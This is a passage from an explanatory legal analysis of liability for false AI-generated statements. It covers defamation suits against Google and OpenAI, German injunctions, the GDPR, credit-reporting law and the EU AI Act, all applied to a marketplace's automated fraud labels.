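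Starbuck's suit against Google has got further. On 24 July 2026 the Delaware court refused to dismiss it, so it can proceed to the exchange of evidence, but no court has decided whether Google is liable. Starbuck alleges that between 14 August and 17 October 2025, Google's AI products produced 22 false statements about him, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and had pleaded guilty after shooting a man. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

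The main difference from Walters is that Starbuck had complained. He had posted about earlier false claims in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The judge had not seen the letters, but they may have listed the same false claims, and the responsible staff may have received them and done nothing. If Starbuck can prove that, it would be evidence of actual malice.

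Google also argued that Starbuck should have alerted the engineers responsible, not the lawyers. Adams was not convinced that the legal department could be excluded from the group responsible for Google's AI output, though Starbuck will eventually have to prove what particular people at Google knew. An operator should therefore assume that a complaint counts from the day any department receives it, and send it straight to someone who can remove the label.

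Other parts of Starbuck's case look weaker. He relies on a statement by Google's AI that the company deliberately engineered it to harm people with his politics. A chatbot that invents criminal convictions could just as easily have invented that statement. The court would not rule the allegation out before seeing evidence, because Delaware law requires only that a claim be conceivable at that stage.

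### What notice does in Germany

German courts can order someone to stop making an unlawful statement without finding fault, although damages usually require fault. Notice still influenced the Munich case. On 2 February 2026 the publishers' lawyers emailed Google, which replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint through the form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

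LG München I did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had clearly complained. But it refused to limit that duty to obvious violations, because Google could compare its own summary with the sources without contacting anyone. In the Aachen case, according to Pfitzer, Google refused the doctor's first request and did not act on a lawyer's warning either. The court remarked that Google would have discovered the error if it had submitted the doctor's objections to its own AI.

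For a marketplace, the equivalent check is to look up the deliveries, not to run the same listing through the model again.

Removing the statement may not end the dispute. The summaries in the Munich case had changed by the time of the judgment, and one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court issued the injunction anyway, because Google had not made a binding promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims, and its software might produce them again. A marketplace that clears a seller and then labels them again at the next screening would have the same problem. If the seller had obtained an injunction, each new label could bring a fine.

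### What the operator's own audit proves

An operator that measures its model's precision creates evidence of what it knew. The marketplace's original model has a precision of 18 percent, so anyone who reads the audit knows that each label is probably false. An operator that published the labels anyway would come close to having the knowledge of falsity that Walters couldn't prove.

An audit that finds a precision of 98 percent would help the operator by showing that it had good reason to believe each label when it published it. If a seller sends in delivery receipts, the operator loses that protection for that seller's label, because it then has specific evidence about the case.

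Skipping the audit does not reduce the operator's legal risk. A private seller needs to prove only negligence, which is easy to prove against an operator that publishes accusations without ever testing them. Reviewers' written reasons also help the operator's defense, because they show what someone checked before the label appeared.

### Whether a disclaimer helps

A disclaimer helped OpenAI in the Georgia case, where the court considered whether a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, and whether the journalist did. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not rely on its answer.

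Google made a similar argument in Delaware, but Adams declined to consider its warnings at that stage because nothing in the record showed their wording, their prominence or who had seen them. Adams also noted that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the false statement. The Georgia ruling therefore may not help Google much, even if its warnings turn out to be clear.

In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court, LG München I, answered that a person who makes a statement is not normally excused just because readers could disprove it through further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The court added that Google's AI summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The summaries contained no hint that they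 might be unreliable, so the court did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have changed the outcome.

A marketplace's disclaimer is less likely to work than ChatGPT's, because the marketplace posts fraud warnings for shoppers to act on and would struggle to argue that no reasonable person would believe them. Shoppers also can't look at the seller's delivery records, whereas the journalist who used ChatGPT had chosen to use a chatbot and had asked it about a document he could check.

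### What a false label could cost

Wolf River Electric's lawsuit may provide a closer test, because it concerns lost business. PPC Land reports that the solar company sued Google in March 2025 over the false summary, which it alleges caused it to lose contracts. It is seeking at least $110 million. The case was back in a Minnesota state court by late 2025, and no court appears to have decided whether Google defamed the company.

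A marketplace seller could have similar evidence, such as a sharp fall in orders on the day the label appeared. Starbuck's claim can survive this stage without lost income. Adams held that Starbuck's alleged emotional distress was enough under Tennessee law, which Google wanted the court to apply. In England, by contrast, a person must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, and a business must show serious financial loss.

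These differences make it hard to include a legal cost in the marketplace's cost ratio. A typical false label may cost the marketplace nothing, because few people sue, but one lawsuit could cost more than the system saves in years. The operator should not lower its estimate of the harm to sellers just because most of them can't afford a lawyer.

### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers living people in the European Union, including those who sell under their own names. It does not protect companies as such, so it did not apply to the Munich publishers. A marketplace may therefore have more legal duties to someone who sells pottery from home than to a large electronics shop.

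Article 5 of the GDPR requires the operator to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Under Article 18, a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can ask the operator to restrict its use while the operator checks it. That gives the marketplace a legal reason to hide a label during an appeal, although it might argue for an exception to protect buyers.

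In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The chatbot mixed this claim with correct details about his family and home town. The group alleges that OpenAI broke the accuracy rule, and argues that the company can't excuse false personal data by telling users that the chatbot makes mistakes.

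The accuracy rule is harder to apply to a suspicion, because "suspected fraud" may accurately record the model's output even if the seller is honest. But an operator that uses this defence admits that the label gives little information about the seller.

Under Article 10, a private company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law allows it. British law expressly extends this to alleged offences. Elsewhere in Europe, it is less clear how far the rule covers a company's own suspicions. But "fraudster" refers to a crime, unlike a count of unrecorded deliveries, so the choice of wording could decide whether the marketplace needs specific legal permission.

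Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In most such cases, the person must still be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

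The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the borrower's legal protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

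The SCHUFA ruling affects suppliers as well as operators. If a marketplace buys a detector and labels nearly every seller it flags, the detector's maker may be the one making the decision in law. A label that costs a seller most of their income probably has a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, although SCHUFA did not concern public labels.

Having a human reviewer takes the marketplace outside Article 22 only if the reviewer makes a real decision. European regulators' guidance requires someone with the authority and competence to change the result. A person who approves 24,400 flags without reading them wouldn't count. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them, and that sending them a formula is not enough.

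In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR that would make it easier to justify automated decisions under a contract. Britain relaxed its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people there can still contest significant automated decisions.

### Credit-reporting law

TransUnion's false alerts broke the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American law that is stricter than defamation law in some ways. A company that regularly supplies reports on people for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or housing must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If someone disputes an entry, the company must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and delete whatever it can't verify. A negligent company is liable for actual losses. TransUnion's faulty name matching led to such a large award because, for wilful violations,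 people can claim 100 to 1,000 dollars each without proving a loss, as well as punitive damages.

A fraud label that helps a shopper choose a kettle probably falls outside the Act, because it serves none of those purposes. The Act also excludes reports that contain only a company's own dealings with the person. This changes if the marketplace sells its labels to lenders or landlords, or adds information from other sources. A website that screens babysitters for parents is even more likely to be covered, because parents use the result to decide whom to hire.

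The operator can't avoid the Fair Credit Reporting Act just by declaring that the Act doesn't apply. In 2012 Spokeo, which sold online profiles of people, paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed them to employers without following the Act. Its website had told users it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the FTC said this disclaimer was not enough.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not give a falsely labelled seller a right to damages. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) noted that the Act lets people complain to a market regulator and leaves their other legal remedies in place. The court still used the Act's definition of a provider to support its view that Google was responsible for the summaries.

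The Act's strictest duties apply when a label is used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. These purposes include monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests, making some decisions about hiring and managing workers, and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not detecting financial fraud. A marketplace's fraud model is therefore probably not high-risk, but a detector that a school runs on exam answers could be.

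The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, records, human oversight and appropriate accuracy, and it lets people affected by certain decisions demand an explanation. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027. A school or employer therefore has to check which date now applies to its system.

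Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already point to it. It is very unlikely to cover a model that reads delivery records, but much more likely to cover one that uses sellers' ages and home addresses to predict who will commit fraud.

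The Act also requires publishers to disclose that text is AI-written if they use it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator that publishes a model's explanation of a fraud label without anyone checking it could arguably come under this rule.

### Claims over AI-text detectors

Writers and students who blame a detector have to decide whom to sue. For students, the school is a more obvious target than the detector's maker because it imposes the punishment and usually has a contract with them. In 2025, for example, a business student who denied using AI sued Yale, but not the maker of the detector GPTZero, after the university suspended him over an exam the detector had flagged.

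A detector company that sends a score privately to one customer has published little. It can argue that it reported a probability and that the customer made the accusation, although the SCHUFA ruling weakens that argument in Europe. It takes a greater risk if it posts the names of suspected authors itself, because the statement and the decision to publish it are then its own.

The FTC's order against Workado protects customers from unsupported accuracy claims but does not compensate writers. Still, a regulator's finding that an accuracy claim was unsupported would help a writer show that someone had relied on the detector carelessly.

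### Design choices and legal questions

The effects below are likely, not certain, and depend on where the seller and the operator are.

| Design choice | Legal question | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep flags internal until a reviewer confirms them | Publication | Leaves little basis for a defamation claim over rejected flags |
| Write the label with the operator's own model | Whose statement it is | Weakens the use of Section 230 and the EU hosting exemption |
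| State a delivery count instead of "fraudster" | Fact or opinion, proof of truth, GDPR Article 10 | Gives the operator a claim it can prove and avoids naming a crime |
| Add "possible" or a general disclaimer | How readers understand the label, fault | Helped OpenAI in Georgia but is unlikely to be enough for a fraud warning |
| Show the label only at checkout | Publication, shared-interest defence | Limits the damage and may support a defence in some American states |
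| Measure precision before publishing | Fault | Helps if the result is good and the operator acts on it, but hurts if it ignores a bad one |
| Hear the seller before publishing | Fault, accuracy | Catches errors, but makes an ignored reply strong evidence against the operator |
| Give reviewers time and authority | Negligence, GDPR Article 22 | Shows care and may mean the decision is not solely automated |
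| Block a cleared label from returning | Injunctions, accuracy | Reduces the risk of repeated violations and fines |
| Sell labels to lenders, landlords or employers | Credit-reporting law | May bring duties to ensure accuracy and investigate disputes |
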